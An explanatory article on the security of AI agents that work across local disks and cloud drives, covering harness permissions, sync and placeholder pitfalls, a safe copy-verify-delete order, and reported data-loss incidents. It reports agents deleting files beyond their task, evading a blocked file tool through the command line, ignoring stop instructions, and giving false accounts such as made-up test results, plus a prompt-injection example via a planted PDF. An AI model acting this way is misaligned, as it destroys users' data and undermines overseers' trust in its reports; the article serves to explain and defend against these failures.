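# Security of AI agents that act on both local files and cloud storage

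## How one agent comes to control a disk and a cloud drive

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before it chooses the next call. As of late 2026, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude) sell agents that can work on a person's hard disk, cloud drive, mailbox and web browser within a single task. The disk, cloud drive and mailbox are separate data stores, each with its own rules on who may read a file and what happens when it is deleted. An agent with access to all three can move between them in a step or two, so a person who asks for one thing may find that several stores have changed.

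The security of such agents covers both damage that someone tricks an agent into doing and damage that an agent can do without an attacker, by misreading a request or by following it exactly but in the wrong place.

### An example task

For example, an office worker whose laptop is short of space asks an agent to move last year's client folder to the company's cloud drive, remove duplicates, and tell a colleague where the folder now is. The 40 GB folder holds 1,000 files, including a list of passwords, a confidential contract and a PDF that an outsider sent. An outside contractor also has access to the destination folder. The request mentions neither the contractor nor any of those three files.

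The user thinks of this as one job, but it requires the agent to copy 40 GB to the cloud, delete the originals to free up space, decide which files count as duplicates and delete those too, and write a message to another person.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. The program around it, called the harness, gives the model a set of tools, carries out its tool calls and applies the permission rules. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

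The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of each available tool, facts about the computer (such as the current folder) and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one operation, such as reading a file or sharing a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the operation, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message and control goes back to the user. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens.

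For the client folder, an early call might list the 1,000 file names. The next might compute a fingerprint of each file's contents to find identical copies, and later calls would copy, delete and send files. The agent bases each choice on earlier results, so an early misreading carries through to the deletions unless the harness pauses for confirmation.

The prompt keeps growing, but a model's context window limits how much text it can take in at a time. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. An agent working through 1,000 files could well reach that length, and it would then choose what to delete and send based on a condensed account of what it found.

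Codex has a built-in tool for running commands on the computer, and users can add other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting harnesses to tools and data sources. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. Codex runs its own command tool in a sandbox, which enforces limits on the files and network connections a command can reach. According to Bolin, the sandbox does not cover MCP tools, which have to enforce their own guardrails. This matters on a laptop, where the MCP servers bundled with plugins for Anthropic's desktop agent run with the same permissions as any other program, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*.

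### Three routes to one cloud folder

The agent in the example can put the client folder on the company drive through a synced folder, a connector or the screen. The files may end up in the same place, but the route determines which authority the agent borrows and how much the harness can observe.

Many people keep a synced folder on their computer. A sync program from the cloud service copies changes, including deletions, in both directions between that folder and its cloud copy. The agent can treat the synced folder as an ordinary directory, and may need only one command to move the client folder into it. That command runs under the user's account on the laptop, and the sync program then uploads the files using its own cloud login. The harness handles the command and the two file paths, but not the upload. A plain directory listing also doesn't show that a contractor can open the synced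 folder.

A connector is a tool that reaches a remote service through its programming interface, using a token, which is a credential that the service issues after the user signs in and agrees to a list of permissions. The Google Drive connector for Claude can upload any type of file, create folders, look up who has access to a file, and share, move or trash files, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*. Claude mirrors the permissions the user already has in the service. OpenAI likewise limits ChatGPT's individual Google connection to content that the connected account can reach, and its *App Security Whitepaper* extends the same principle to Codex and to software that customers build on its models. This limit may be loose in a company where most staff can open most folders. The harness can see an agent's actions most clearly when they go through connectors, because each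 call names an operation and its target. A rule can therefore treat "share" differently from "upload", and the agent can check who has access to the destination before it sends anything there.

With computer use, the model receives screenshots and returns clicks and keystrokes to operate software. The agent needs no new token because it uses accounts the user has already signed in to. OpenAI lets ChatGPT work this way in the user's regular Chrome browser. The harness receives a screenshot and the position of a click, and has to infer from the screenshot that the click will share a folder. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* adds that no sandbox separates Claude from the applications. The user approves each application separately, but clicking a link in an approved mail program can open a browser the user never approved. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the browser window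 but cannot stop the link from opening.

Users do not always choose the route. In Cowork, Claude tries a connector first, then the browser, then the screen, an order Anthropic describes as most precise tool first. A restriction on one route may not apply to the next. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* warns that even if a user sets Claude to ask before every use of a connector tool, Claude may be able to get the same information through a different tool without asking. The type of account can also limit the choice. ChatGPT's SharePoint app reaches OneDrive files in work and school accounts, but OpenAI does not support personal OneDrive accounts in it, so ChatGPT would have to reach personal files through a synced folder or the screen.

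### Authority that comes with the account

On every route, the agent gets its access from an account that existed before the task. This is called ambient authority, which means power that a program has because of whose account it runs under, not because the task needs it. The example task needs access to one folder on the laptop, permission to add files to one folder in the cloud, and the means to send one message. But a token for the drive may open every file the user can open, and the user's account on the laptop can open the tax returns as well as the client folder.

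In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compare agents with conventional operating systems, which have acquired protections over five decades. The title refers to the processor mode in which the core of an operating system runs without restrictions. The researchers took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for each one's counterpart in deployed agents. They found equivalents for 11 and judged 65 to be missing, including the separation of privileges and the transactions that let a system undo a half-finished change. They based most of these judgments on documentation, source code and earlier papers. They also tested 25 of the mechanisms on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI). Of the results, 16 matched the analysis, seven made it more precise and two overturned it.

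Li and colleagues claim that a model's output runs with "the full authority of the host user." This describes the starting point better than every installation because, as they also note, approval prompts and sandboxes narrow that authority at the agent's boundary. The extent depends on the product and its settings.

### What the products may do by default

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. It runs on Anthropic's servers, and since October 6, 2026 this includes new tasks that Pro and Max subscribers start on the desktop. Through the Claude Desktop app, it can reach only the folders on the user's computer that the user has connected. Claude can read and write files in those folders and, with permission, permanently delete them. Anthropic states that its servers process any local file Claude opens this way, so if the agent in the example opens the password list to see what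 it is, the passwords are sent to Anthropic's servers.

Cowork has a manual mode in which the user approves actions, an automatic mode in which an automated check reviews them, and a mode that skips approvals. Automatic mode is becoming the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, while Enterprise plans mostly start in manual mode. In automatic mode, a connector tool that would otherwise need approval runs without a prompt unless the check flags it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions. Tools that the user has set to "Always allow" skip the check unless the connector marks them as destructive. The Google Drive connector prompts the user by default before sharing, moving or trashing a file, but only outside automatic mode.

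The rules for deleting a file depend on how Claude reaches it. In Cowork, Claude needs the user's consent to permanently delete files, whatever the mode, but in automatic mode it can move a Google Drive file to the trash without asking. Anthropic lists permanent deletion among the things Claude cannot do in the browser. When Claude controls the screen, it is trained to avoid modifying or deleting files, but Anthropic tells users that this training does not replace blocking sensitive applications.

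Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, works on any files in a folder and can use the same Anthropic directory of MCP connectors as Cowork. Recent versions start in an automatic mode in which a second model reviews actions before they run. According to Anthropic, users can also select a mode that lets the agent edit files and run the standard commands for moving and deleting them inside the working folder without asking. Anthropic also describes writing as "strictly confined" to the project folder, although Claude Code can read files elsewhere. Experiments by Li and colleagues give some reason for caution about such boundaries. In the agents they tested, the checks were built into individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused succeeded through the command line.

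OpenAI covers the same functions with two products, ChatGPT Work for general tasks and Codex for software. On the web and on phones, Work runs in the cloud and cannot directly open files on the user's computer. In the desktop app, it can use local folders and desktop programs with the user's permission, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. According to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's permissions guide, the recommended starting mode lets the agent read and edit files in the current workspace and run routine commands, but it must ask before using the internet or going beyond the workspace. These limits leave a gap when the workspace contains a synced folder, because moving the client folder there is a local file operation for the agent, and the sync software does the uploading.

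The default permission level for cloud services connected to ChatGPT is "Allow low-risk actions", which applies unless another policy overrides it. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists deleting a file and changing sharing settings as examples of actions that may call for extra review, in which case ChatGPT asks for confirmation or refuses. Dropbox, however, tells its customers that ChatGPT will request permission before making any change to their data, including creating files and share links. Under OpenAI's wording, ChatGPT could make a change rated as low-risk without asking. Because OpenAI runs the harness, its wording is the safer one to plan by.

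### Accidents, attacks and three kinds of harm

Prompt injection happens when an agent reads content containing text that the model treats as an instruction. It is possible because the model receives the user's request, file contents and tool output as parts of one prompt. Codex labels messages by role to indicate how much weight each should have, but the labels don't guarantee that the model will weigh them that way. The outsider who sent the PDF in the client folder could have included a sentence asking any agent that opened the file to share the folder more widely, without needing a password or access to the laptop.

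Anthropic names two conditions for a successful attack: the agent can read material from outside the user's trusted sources, and it can take actions that could harm the user. Removing either makes an attack harder. The example meets both, since the agent may well open the PDF while looking for duplicates and needs at least a way to send messages to finish the job.

In an attack, someone plants text or a tool for the agent to come across. In an accident, nobody intends harm, and the damage comes from an unclear request, a bad guess by the model or a service that behaves in a way the agent did not allow for. The distinction matters for choosing defences, because a filter that catches planted instructions does not help a user whose agent has misjudged which files are duplicates, whereas a limit on deletion helps in both cases. The harness may be unable to distinguish an attack from an accident,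 because the tool call that shares a folder by mistake is the same call an attacker would want.

The harm takes three forms. A wrong action changes something the user did not mean to change. For example, the agent might treat two versions of the contract as duplicates because their names match, and delete the signed one. A leak gives data to someone who should not have it. An irreversible change cannot be undone, as when the agent deletes the originals after an upload that silently missed some files.

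One event can belong to more than one of these. If the agent moves the whole folder to the destination exactly as the user asked, the contractor can open the password list, even though no attacker was involved. The user can withdraw the contractor's access an hour later, but the contractor will still have any copy they already downloaded, and the passwords in it will work until someone changes them.

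## What happens where local files and cloud storage meet

An agent that moves files between a local disk and a cloud drive has to follow each store's rules correctly, even though the files can look the same in a directory listing. It also has to handle transfers that fail halfway, when neither store can undo changes already made on the other.

### Deletions that travel

A sync program passes on deletions like any other change, and Google's *Stream & mirror files with Drive for desktop* states that a change on one device shows up everywhere. Dropbox's *Delete and restore* explains that a file deleted from the Dropbox folder on a laptop also disappears from the website and the phone app, and from other computers at their next sync. Microsoft describes the same behaviour for OneDrive. Anyone with editing rights to a shared Dropbox folder can delete a file for every member.

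Suppose the agent in the example has moved the client folder into a OneDrive folder and waited for the upload to finish. The laptop is still short of space, because OneDrive by default keeps a local copy of files created on that computer. Deleting the local copy would free the 40 GB, but it would also delete the cloud copy. The user needs OneDrive's "Free up space" command, which removes a file's contents from the laptop and leaves the file in the cloud. An agent that treats the folder as an ordinary directory has no particular reason to look for that command.

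### Files that only look local

"Free up space" leaves a placeholder, which looks like any other file in the folder but whose contents exist only online. OneDrive has created placeholders by default since version 23.066 of its sync program, according to Microsoft's *Save disk space with OneDrive Files On-Demand for Windows*. Google Drive's default "streaming" mode also keeps files in the cloud until someone opens them or marks them for offline use, while its "mirroring" mode keeps a full copy on the computer.

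Windows desktop search can find a placeholder by name but can't search its contents, so an agent that searches for "password" before sharing a folder could miss the password list. Opening a placeholder downloads the file, so an agent that computes a fingerprint of every file to find duplicates may download gigabytes to a laptop that has no room for them. Without an internet connection, the agent can't read these files at all.

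A placeholder takes up almost no disk space, so it's easy to mistake for a leftover file. Deleting one removes the file from OneDrive on all devices and online, and Microsoft's *Restore deleted files or folders in OneDrive* says the file will not appear in the computer's own recycle bin. According to Microsoft, dragging a placeholder from the OneDrive folder to another folder on the laptop downloads the file there and removes it from OneDrive. Other people can lose access to the file as a result.

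### One name, several files

On a disk, a folder path and a file name together identify one file, so a program that saves a second file with the same path and name either replaces the first or gets an error. Google Drive identifies each file by a unique ID and allows several files in one folder to have the same name.

The difference has caused trouble for rclone, a program that copies files between disks and cloud services. According to *Google Drive Duplicate File Handling*, a post on the rclone forum, the program tries to handle same-named files, but its logic fails when there are more than two. In another forum post, *Unable to move Native Google Docs of the same name*, a user reports moving three Google Docs with the same name and finding only one afterward. The user suggests that rclone was tracking the files by name instead of by ID, which is plausible, though this is one user's account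 of one command.

An agent told to trash "contract.pdf" can trash the wrong file if the destination folder holds two files with that name. An agent using a connector can look up the file's ID and act on that, but one working through a synced folder has only the names to go by.

### Access that changes on arrival

Copying a file within Google Drive does not copy its sharing settings. According to Google's *Create file*, the person who makes the copy owns it, and a copy placed in a shared folder takes on that folder's permissions. As a result, people who never had access to the original may be able to read the copy, and colleagues who could open the original may be unable to open the copy. When a program copies a Google document, it gets only the unresolved comments, and only if it requests them.

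A file uploaded from a laptop has no cloud sharing settings of its own, so the destination folder determines who can read it. The contractor in the example gains access this way. The agent never makes a "share" call, so a rule that requires approval for sharing would not stop it. The rule would have to apply to uploads into folders that other people can open.

If the agent noticed its mistake and moved the password list to the trash, the contractor might still be able to open it. Google says that when a file's owner trashes it, others can keep opening it until Google permanently deletes it, by default after 30 days. The agent would have to remove the contractor's access separately.

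File ownership can cause a different problem when a company gives an agent its own account. Google offers service accounts, which belong to a program instead of a person. Files created through a service account belong to that account, and if an administrator deletes the account, Google immediately deletes every file it owns. An agent that uploads through the user's own sign-in avoids this problem.

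### How long a deleted file can come back

All three services keep deleted files for a while before erasing them. The table below lists the periods that Microsoft, Google and Dropbox publish. Stony Brook University's *Recovering Deleted Files from Google Drive and Restoring Previous Versions* gives the period for Google's shared drives, which hold files for a team.

| Service | Recovery period | What can shorten or change it |
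|---|---|---|
| OneDrive, personal | 30 days | If the recycle bin is full, the oldest items go after three days |
| OneDrive, work or school | 93 days | An administrator can change the period |
| Google Drive, including shared drives | 30 days | Emptying the trash deletes the files at once |
| Dropbox Basic, Plus and Family | 30 days | Permanent deletion by the user |
| Dropbox Professional, Standard, Essentials and Business | 180 days | Permanent deletion, or a company's data disposition policy |
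| Dropbox Advanced, Enterprise, Education and Business Plus | 365 days | Permanent deletion, or a company's data disposition policy |

The three-day limit matters more for agents than for people, who rarely delete 40 GB at once. A large clean-up by an agent could fill a personal OneDrive recycle bin and shorten the time left to restore files already in it.

Dropbox keeps earlier versions of changed files for the same periods. On most paid plans, Rewind can also return a whole folder to an earlier state, which is useful when an agent's mistake involves hundreds of edits, renames and deletions. Rewind cannot recover permanently deleted files or restore someone's membership of a folder. Dropbox's version history also excludes Google Docs and Microsoft Office Online files, which have their own version controls. Microsoft 365 subscribers can likewise restore their entire OneDrive to an earlier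 time.

When a person deletes a file in Windows File Explorer or the Mac's Finder, it normally goes to the Recycle Bin or Trash. Agents often bypass this step by using the standard command-line tools, which delete the file directly. If the file was in a synced folder, the cloud service may still have it, because the sync program passes the deletion on and the service handles it like any other deletion. A file outside every synced folder can't be recovered this way. The client folder is therefore most exposed before the upload, when a single command could remove the only copy.

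### A move is a copy followed by a delete

When a user moves a folder within one disk, the computer normally changes only the record of where the folder is. This change either happens completely or not at all. Google Drive can similarly move a file by changing the folder listed as its parent. But to move a file from a laptop to the cloud, a program must copy the data across a network and then delete the original.

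Databases protect this kind of two-step change with a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. A transaction across two stores requires both to hold their changes ready until a coordinator signals them to commit. A laptop's file system and a cloud drive have no shared coordinator. The cloud service can confirm that it has saved a file, but it can't make the laptop wait for that confirmation before deleting the original, so the agent or the script it writes has to enforce the wait.

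Suppose the agent writes a script that uploads the 1,000 files and then deletes the client folder. The connection drops after 700 files. The script doesn't check for errors, so it goes on to delete the whole folder instead of only the files that arrived. The other 300 files, about 12 GB of client records if the files are of similar size, are now on neither the laptop nor the cloud drive. The delete command succeeded, so an agent that reads only the last line of output could tell the colleague that the folder is ready.

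People who switch Google Drive from mirroring to streaming have to delete the old local folder. Google warns that if they delete it before the upload has finished, they will lose any files that have not yet reached the cloud.

A synced folder makes the failure harder to notice. Moving the client folder into it takes only a moment because both are on the same disk, and the agent gets a success message. At an upload speed of 20 megabits per second, the sync program then needs about four and a half hours to send the 40 GB. During that time, the local directory lists all 1,000 files, whether or not they have reached the cloud. In streaming mode, Google Drive keeps changes not yet uploaded in a local cache, and Google says these changes can be lost if the cache is cleared or corrupted. An agent trying to free disk space might well judge a large cache safe to clear.

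Now suppose the script does stop at the error, before deleting any of the 1,000 originals, and the agent runs the upload again from the beginning. On a disk, this would typically overwrite the first 700 copies. On Google Drive, each upload creates a new file with its own ID, so the folder ends up with 1,700 files, 700 of which are duplicates. The agent could later remove the duplicates by comparing contents. But if a colleague has edited one of the first copies, it no longer matches its duplicate, and the agent has to work out which version to keep.

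Resuming at file 701 is better but not exact. The cloud service may have saved file 701 just before the connection failed, with the confirmation never reaching the laptop. From the laptop, this looks the same as an upload that never arrived.

A program can avoid creating duplicates by asking Google for up to 1,000 file IDs in advance, just enough for the client folder, and assigning one to each file before the first upload attempt. If it retries a file that did arrive, Google returns a "409 Conflict" error instead of creating a duplicate. This makes the upload idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. The method doesn't work for most of Google's own document formats or for uploads that Drive converts into them. The script has to recognise that a 409 can mean the file is already there, and it should save the list of IDs to disk, because a list kept only in the agent's context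 may be lost when the harness condenses a long conversation.

### The safe order

The remedy is to copy the files, compare checksums and only then delete the originals. A checksum is the same kind of fingerprint that the agent uses to find duplicates. If even one character of the file changes, the checksum almost certainly changes too. For the client folder, the order would be:

1. List every file with its path, size and checksum, and save the list outside the client folder.
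2. Check who can open the destination folder, then upload each file under its assigned ID.
3. Get a checksum for each cloud copy from the cloud service, or download the copy again and compute one, and compare it with the list.
4. Delete only the originals whose checksums match, after confirming that they have not changed since step 1.

The checksum in step 3 has to come from the copy in cloud storage. If the agent computes it from the synced folder on the laptop, it may be checking the same data it started with, which would not show whether the upload worked.

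With this order, the broken connection does much less damage. The comparison finds 700 matches and 300 missing files. The agent can delete the 700 originals, which frees about 28 GB, and send the other 300 again. If the script crashes at any point, every file still exists in at least one place. At worst, an extra copy takes up storage and needs some tidying up.

This order is a problem on a laptop with little free disk space, because copying the client folder into a synced folder, instead of moving it, can take up another 40 GB until the originals are deleted. The agent can reduce the extra space needed by working in batches of, say, 50 files, or avoid the second local copy by uploading through a connector.

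Matching checksums show only that the contents arrived intact, and they won't match if Drive has converted a Word file into a Google document. A match does not show who can read the copy or whether the agent picked the right files, so it makes sense to keep the originals for some time after the check. This is a simple form of the staged execution covered later.

### Three reported losses

In February 2026, venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. Claude asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder with 15 years of her photos. Davidov's post on X, quoted in The Indian Express' *I nearly had a heart attack*, says this happened while the agent was trying to rename something, so the permission he gave may have had little to do with the deletion. In a screenshot quoted in Landymore's *Blundering Husband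 Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife's PC*, Claude says its script ran a forced delete command on a folder it had treated as empty.

Davidov couldn't find the photos in the trash, because the agent had deleted them from the command line, or in iCloud Drive, which had already synced the new folder structure. His wife had no Time Machine backup, and disk recovery tools found nothing. Apple's support staff then pointed him to an iCloud feature that keeps removed files for 30 days, and he wrote that he was watching tens of thousands of files load. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that more than 15,000 photos were lost and that Apple helped him restore them.

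All three reports rely on Davidov's posts and his screenshot, and none includes a log of the commands or a statement from Anthropic. The screenshot supports his account of the deletion, but a model's explanation of its own mistake is weaker evidence than a log. His posts are the only evidence of how many files were recovered.

The second case is much less certain. It comes from *Critical Data Mismanagement and Accidental 100GB Migration by AI Agent*, a complaint on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The user says that on May 10, 2026 they asked the agent to back up one project to OneDrive every 15 minutes. According to the post, the agent instead moved the entire D: drive, more than 100 GB, into a folder that OneDrive was syncing, and sales data and tax filings disappeared from their usual locations, leaving only placeholders on the computer.

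Support replied that the data was almost certainly recoverable if the agent had moved the files and not deleted them. They advised the user to make OneDrive download everything, and to wait for a green check mark on each file before copying it back to the D: drive. They also asked for the exact commands, the request ID and the Cursor version. The thread shows no answer, so it's impossible to tell whether the agent moved the drive, whether OneDrive's own settings contributed, or whether the files came back. The account fits the way OneDrive handles placeholders, but it is a single unverified complaint.

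William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reported the third loss on X on November 6, 2026. He had asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of constitutional law notes and gone to lunch. When he came back, Claude told him it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* quotes the message, in which Claude also said it had found one wrong page reference but not yet corrected it, and asked whether he could restore the files from Dropbox. Baude confirmed in a reply that he had asked only for the page numbers to be updated, according to *教授法学教授尝试利用 Anthropic 更新讲义页码，反被 AI 删除全年课堂笔记* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

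Baude recovered all his files. NDTV credits Dropbox's version history, while Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* says only that he recovered them via Dropbox. He may have used the separate page for deleted files, which Dropbox recommends for this situation. The evidence is stronger than for the Cursor complaint because Baude, a named professor, described his own loss publicly and posted a screenshot. But the press coverage again relies on one person's posts, and the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo notes that the version of Claude and the cause of the deletion are unknown.

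In Davidov's case, synchronisation removed the photos from iCloud Drive soon after they were deleted from the computer, but Apple could return them only because synchronisation had copied them to iCloud earlier. Baude's files were also restored because Dropbox already had them. The 300 client files in the example never reached the cloud, so no recovery period would apply to them.

Both men also learned of the loss quickly because Claude told them. Had it said nothing, Baude would probably have noticed within days that his current syllabus was gone. But he might not have opened his notes from 2023 until he next taught the course, and by then a recovery period of 30 or even 180 days could have run out.

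## How agents choose the wrong action, target or scope

The command that deleted the Davidov family's photos worked correctly, but the agent ran it on the wrong folder. A badly chosen command can still be valid, in which case the computer reports no error.

### Six kinds of wrong choice

Sometimes an agent works towards a goal the user never set. The office worker in the example wants the client folder in the cloud because the laptop is full. An agent that treats freeing space as the goal could delete the largest files in the folder and report success. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in some of them the agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive or rename.

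An agent can also have the right goal but apply it too widely. Asked to remove duplicates from the client folder, it might search the whole disk and delete a contract template that another client's folder needs. In one of the reports, an agent told to delete only the files it had created deleted all of the project's code.

Agents can easily confuse tools that do nearly the same thing. An agent sending a colleague a link to a folder could use the folder's existing address, which opens only for people who already have access, or create a new link that opens for anyone who has it. Deleting a file from a OneDrive folder instead of using "Free up space" is the same kind of mistake. Zhong and colleagues don't count mix-ups between similar tools separately, so it is hard to say how common they are.

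The agent can choose the right tool and still give it the wrong target. Suppose the client folder is called `Client files 2025`. On a Mac or Linux computer, the command line treats spaces as separators, so `rm -r Client files 2025` tries to delete three items, named `Client`, `files` and `2025`. If another folder is called `Client`, the command deletes that one and leaves the intended folder in place. Quotation marks around the name would prevent this.

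A single stray argument can greatly widen the scope of a delete command. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted Claude's diagnosis after Claude Code had deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. The command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three targets look like ordinary project folders, but `~/` means the user's entire home directory.

The same fault can be harder to spot in a script. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a case from August 2026 in which the developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to delete temporary files left behind by other agents. Claude tested the script's safeguard on dangerous targets, including his home directory, and the safeguard correctly identified them. But the test's own clean-up step reused the same variable name and deleted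 the home directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other sources.

Sometimes the agent acts on wrong or outdated information about the files. Suppose it computes fingerprints at 10:00 and finds two identical copies of the contract. At 10:05, the user adds a clause to one of them. At 10:15, the agent deletes that copy because its list still shows the two as duplicates. The safe order's final check before deletion would detect the change.

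Finally, an instruction may have no effect. If the user begins with "never delete a signed contract", the model may fail to follow the instruction even though it is still in the prompt, or the harness may drop it when condensing a long conversation. Zhong and colleagues separate these cases because even a more capable model can't follow an instruction it no longer receives.

TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes an incident from late February 2026 involving Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta. An agent called OpenClaw worked as intended on her small test inbox, but in her real Gmail account it deleted and archived hundreds of emails while she was telling it to stop. The article does not establish why her instructions failed. Whatever the cause, a small trial is a poor test of whether an agent will keep to its instructions on a large job, because the trial may end before the harness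 needs to condense the conversation.

### What 290 public reports contain

Zhong and colleagues gathered reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, with the most about Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

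The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, which demonstrate a way to attack an agent. The other 83 were weaknesses, or flaws with no demonstrated harm. To label impact and cause, they first analysed 100 reports by hand and wrote definitions. An AI agent then labelled all 290, which let them compare its labels with their own on the first 100. They reviewed its output by hand and kept refining the definitions.

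The figures on impact cover the 207 incidents and exploits, leaving out reports where the relevant fact is unknown. Agents overwrote or otherwise wrongly changed files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Overwriting can be as bad as deletion, since some agents replaced source files with placeholder text and others cut files down to zero bytes. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files, personal files or secrets. While installing an MCP server, one agent corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, and the user lost the configuration and access tokens for every server.

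The reports suggest that Davidov and Baude were unusual in learning of their losses from the agent. Where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as made-up test results, in 11%. Right after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred. The agent's closing message is therefore not a reliable check on its work.

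Most users noticed the harm at once (83%), but 10% found out later and 8% remained unaware. Researchers reported the cases in that last group, which typically involved silent theft of credentials. Among cases with a known recovery outcome, 40% were unrecoverable (23% with total data loss and 17% with partial loss). Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, for example from backups, and 31% were easy to undo.

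The researchers analyzed causes in all 290 reports. The model contributed to 168, the harness to 218 and the user's review of actions to 105. The counts add up to more than 290 because one report can have several causes, and the finer categories below overlap for the same reason.

| Cause | Reports | Example from the reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model: wrong action | 130 | The agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the home directory |
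| Model: instruction not followed | 56 | The user's rule dropped out when the harness condensed the session |
| Model: prompt injection | 21 | Text on a web page led the agent to leak secrets |
| Harness: guardrail failed | 147 | The file tool blocked a deletion, so the agent used `rm` |
| Harness: fixed policy did not fit the task | 130 | A user switched off delete protection to clean up duplicates and later lost 90% of the project |
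| User: automatic approval | 80 | The user allowed everything to avoid hundreds of prompts |
| User: uninformative prompt | 31 | The user approved `python3 setup.py` without seeing what the script would do |

Among the 130 wrong actions, 76 involved a wrong goal, 50 too wide a scope and 27 incorrect use of a tool. Of the 56 reports with unfollowed instructions, the model ignored an instruction in 38, and in 28 the harness had dropped one. Prompt injection accounts for only 21 of the 290 reports, so a user who worries only about attackers would overlook most of the reported problems.

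The harness appears in more reports than the model, which may partly reflect how the researchers collected them. The count of causes includes the 83 weaknesses, even though nobody had demonstrated harm from them, and a way around a command filter is by definition a flaw in the harness. The overlap between causes is still informative, because a model's bad choice does damage only if the harness carries it out.

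These numbers can't be read as failure rates, because people post about an agent when something goes wrong and nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble. Claude Code may lead the list because it has many users, or because its users tend to file public reports. People are also more likely to post about a dramatic loss than about a mistake that takes a minute to undo, which would push up the share of unrecoverable cases. And because people can't report damage they haven't noticed, the 83% figure for users who noticed at once probably overstates how visible these errors are.

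The sample also consists mostly of programmers working with local files, so it provides little evidence about how often an office agent shares the wrong cloud folder. It does establish that each of these failures has happened to someone, usually with a description of how. The researchers went on to build YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them.

### How clearing a cache emptied a drive

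A user reported that an agent in Google's programming tool Antigravity deleted everything on his D: drive on November 27, 2025, and he supported his account with chat text and a video. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies him as Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece who knows a little web programming. He wanted an app for rating photos and sorting them into folders by rating.

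According to Windows Central, the user was fixing a problem in the app, which required restarting its server and, to do that, deleting the server's cache of temporary files. The plan was reasonable up to that point, but the agent then ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026).

On Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` turns off the confirmation prompt. The last part, `d:\`, is the top of the drive. If the cache had been in `d:\photo-app\cache`, for example, the right command would have differed only in its longer path. The agent had the right goal and tool but used the wrong argument. A misplaced quotation mark can cut a path short in this way, though the model may simply have written the wrong path.

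Tassos was using Turbo mode, in which Antigravity runs commands without asking. A confirmation prompt might have helped, but only if he had recognised `d:\` as the whole drive. When he asked whether he had given permission to delete the drive's contents, the agent replied that he had not and that its command had targeted the root of the drive by mistake.

The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin, and he could not recover the files. According to The Register, he had already backed up most of them on another drive. He accepted part of the blame for trusting the tool and put the rest on Google for letting it issue such a command unchecked.

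The reported command is consistent with the damage, and Tassos published an 11-minute video of his console and the agent's replies. But the explanation comes from the agent, which reviewed the logs itself, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of a How-To Geek article. Google told The Register that it was aware of the report and was investigating, but did not confirm the cause.

In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, another user reports that Antigravity wiped personal folders on a C: drive, again without sending them to the Recycle Bin. This is also a user's account, and two similar complaints aren't enough to tell how often this happens.

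### The files behind 614 junctions

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his live files in 103 seconds. He had asked it to make 11 repairs to software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar, he had told it to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the repairs went smoothly.

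The eleventh involved a "mirror", a test copy of the working environment. The old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to folders elsewhere on the computer. These junctions pointed to the developer's live files. They saved space because the mirror didn't need its own copies of the live folders, but they also meant that deleting something inside the mirror could delete files outside it.

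The press reports give the following sequence:

1. Claude Code found that the project's own script, `build_mirror.py`, could not refresh the existing mirror in place.
2. It wrote a separate clean-up script to remove the old mirror, with a safeguard that was supposed to keep the script away from linked folders.
3. The script deleted the mirror's 7,332 files, as intended, but also went through junctions into the live folders and deleted another 48,218 files there.
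4. The deletion also removed the folders in which Git, the developer's version-control system, stored the contents and history of his files.

Git's index, a list of 7,221 file paths, survived but was of little use because Git no longer had the files' contents. The developer admitted that he had not been keeping his work on GitHub properly. Doing so would have given him a copy on another computer.

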